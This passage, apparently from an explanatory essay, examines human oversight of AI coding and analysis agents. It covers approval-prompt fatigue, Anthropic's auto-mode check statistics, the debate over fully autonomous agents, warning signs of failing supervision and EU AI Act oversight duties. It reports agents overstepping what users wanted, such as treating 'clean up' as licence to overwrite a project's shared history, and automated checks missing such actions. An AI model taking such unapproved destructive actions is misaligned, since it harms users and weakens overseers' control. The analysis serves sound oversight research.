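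Anthropic also looked at real sessions from accounts that allow it to use their data. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary work than the tester study, but users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. A model graded the harm, and the rates may differ among all sessions.

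Even with these doubts, many small approvals are weak evidence that anyone is in control. Suppose one request in a hundred is dangerous, and the hydrologist approves every safe one and stops 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The chance that a request she approves is dangerous is then about 0.87%, down from 1% before her review. At the rate found after 50 prompts, it is 0.95%. Her approvals are not good evidence of trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

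The 39% rejection rate for plans is more encouraging, since people who reject that many are presumably reading at least some. A plan also gives them more to judge by, because they can compare it with what they want. But the rate doesn't show whether they reject the flawed ones. If ten plans in a hundred had a serious flaw, people who rejected 39 could have caught all ten or none. Many of the rejections may have been requests to do the work another way. In the earlier experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted plausible but faulty plans, which is a reason to expect some misses.

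### From approving to monitoring

If small approvals achieve so little, the supervisor could stop giving them and instead approve the plan, leave routine actions to an automated check, and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have already bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at some point, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

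The best argument for the change is that attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second system's routine requests use up the attention the person needs for the dangerous one, even though referring more actions looks safer. If the hydrologist has an hour a day for requests, she can spend twelve minutes on each of five or about seven seconds on each of 500.

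Many approval prompts also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let everything through automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, typically because it showed the command instead of its effect on the files. A short command to run a script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script, and even a careful reading of the prompt would not reveal what the script contains.

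*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes forms of oversight beyond approving or rejecting each action, including reviewing a plan before the agent starts, having the agent report its uncertainty, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting the agent midway.

Bainbridge thought people could not monitor a machine just by watching it. A hydrologist who stops approving the agent's actions and instead watches its messages all afternoon may have replaced a poor check with a worse one. She needs an alarm that goes off when she is needed, but Bainbridge pointed out that somebody then has to notice when the alarm has stopped working.

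Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of the automated check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when someone asked Claude to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, the check treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

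The person has an advantage over the machine in knowing what she meant. The hydrologist may miss a dangerous command after reviewing fifty dull ones, but if someone asks whether "tidy the project folder" was meant to include last year's surveys, she can answer at once. The tester study could not measure this advantage, because the testers had no intentions of their own for the check to misread. This is a reason to use the automated check for routine actions and ask her when her intent is unclear. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

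Rules written in advance can also fail to stop an agent from overreaching. In the experiment on permission policies, the rules people wrote blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than approving each action did, in an initial sample of 94 people. Only 16 of them had written rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the researchers found a similar result after adding more participants. The hydrologist's statement of what the agent may do could have the same weakness. Before relying on it, she could list ten actions she would want to stop and check how many her wording allows.

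### The dispute over full autonomy

Some researchers think no form of supervision justifies giving an agent complete freedom. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems on five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level the model chooses between paths, at the third it chooses tools, and at the fourth it decides whether to continue. At the highest level it writes and runs new code.

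Mitchell and colleagues examined values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and concluded that the risks to people grow as people give up control. Developers can limit an agent that uses only the functions they gave it, for instance by blocking contact with outsiders, but an agent that can write and run any code can do things that nobody thought to block. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit from this top level of autonomy that would make up for the risk, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control.

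The main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that people make mistakes too, and that a more independent machine could correct for human error or help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a system that could do this should remain under some human control.

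A harder objection is that human control may be only nominal. A person who stops one dangerous command in seven does not make the system much safer, but their presence may reassure everyone else. Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable ways to override an agent, clear limits on what it can do, and methods of verifying that it stays within them, rather than more approval prompts. The approval data strengthen the case for these measures. It also helped that the missile warning, unlike a routine prompt, was extraordinary and that people had independent information to compare it with.

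The argument's scope depends on how full autonomy is defined. The flood agent would be at the top level because it writes and runs code. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", and an agent confined to one computer with no email account has many such constraints. By that definition, much of the practical dispute is about which constraints to keep. Auto-GCAS, which takes control of an aircraft without asking the pilot, would count as constrained because engineers fixed its manoeuvre in advance.

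Their paper analyzes product descriptions and other people's research, and does not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. It makes a good case against removing the constraints, but it cannot settle how many of the decisions within them a person needs to approve.

### Signs that supervision is failing

The hydrologist is unlikely to notice her attention fading while it happens, but she can look for its effects.

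| Sign | Innocent explanation | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves requests without delay | The requests are trivial | Let an automated check handle routine actions, and ask her about the few that matter | The check beat people at stopping planted commands, but that study did not test whether fewer requests make people read better |
| She can't restate the current plan | It changed while she was away | Write it out from memory before approving the next stage | Untested here; a display of the agent's assumptions made error-finding faster but not clearly more accurate |
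| She has rejected nothing for weeks | The work is good | Plant known errors in copies of the model and count how many she finds | Useful for measuring detection; untested here as a way to improve it |
| The agent's actions surprise her | Her instructions were vague | Read the record of changes and narrow the handover until she can predict the next ones | Untested here |

An unbroken run of approvals means more the longer it is. Finding nothing wrong in 20 pieces of work would prove little, even if one in 20 deserved rejection, as with her sample of 20 modelling choices. After 60 approvals in a row, she should suspect either that the agent is better than she thought or that she has stopped looking.

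She can find out which by having a colleague plant errors in the agent's work. The colleague needs to plant more than a few, because someone who catches only 13.6% of errors would still have a 77% chance of finding at least one of ten. Catching one therefore wouldn't show that she catches most of them. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a machine's failures would make operators distrust it. The colleague can avoid that by telling her afterwards which errors were planted, so that she doesn't blame the agent for them.

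The evidence on better displays comes from three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. With the ordinary display, a long list of steps and summaries, people missed small but important errors. One person ordering a pizza read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket held two.

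The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. A flowchart of the agent's process did worst, partly because people accepted wrong answers when the process looked reasonable. A summary of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions did best and became the basis for the final display. With that display, people found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster but were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, but with a clearer display the hydrologist could be just as likely to miss a mistake and less likely to check again.

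None of the four signs would directly show that the hydrologist's skill had faded. To check her skill, she can repeat her own part of the roughness tests from the first project and compare her score with last year's. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes the same for people who work with agents, and also suggests rotating them between assisted and unassisted work. If the hydrologist handled the gravel yards herself in every town, she would get some of this practice anyway.

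That paper also proposes that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its work. The hydrologist does benefit on Wednesday night, because she can go to bed once she approves the work. A colleague with no deadline could make the last check instead. Accountability may also help. Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those experiments predate today's agents, and the practice periods and separate roles remain proposals for this kind of work.

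### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

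These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to bring most of them in from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The duties probably would not cover the flood model, because the Act's list includes safety components used in running a water supply but not maps for planning a wall.

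The Act requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, because training does little to protect people from it. A company could provide a stop button, a manual and a trained employee who still approves nearly everything. An inspector could check for this by planting a few errors and seeing whether the employee catches them.
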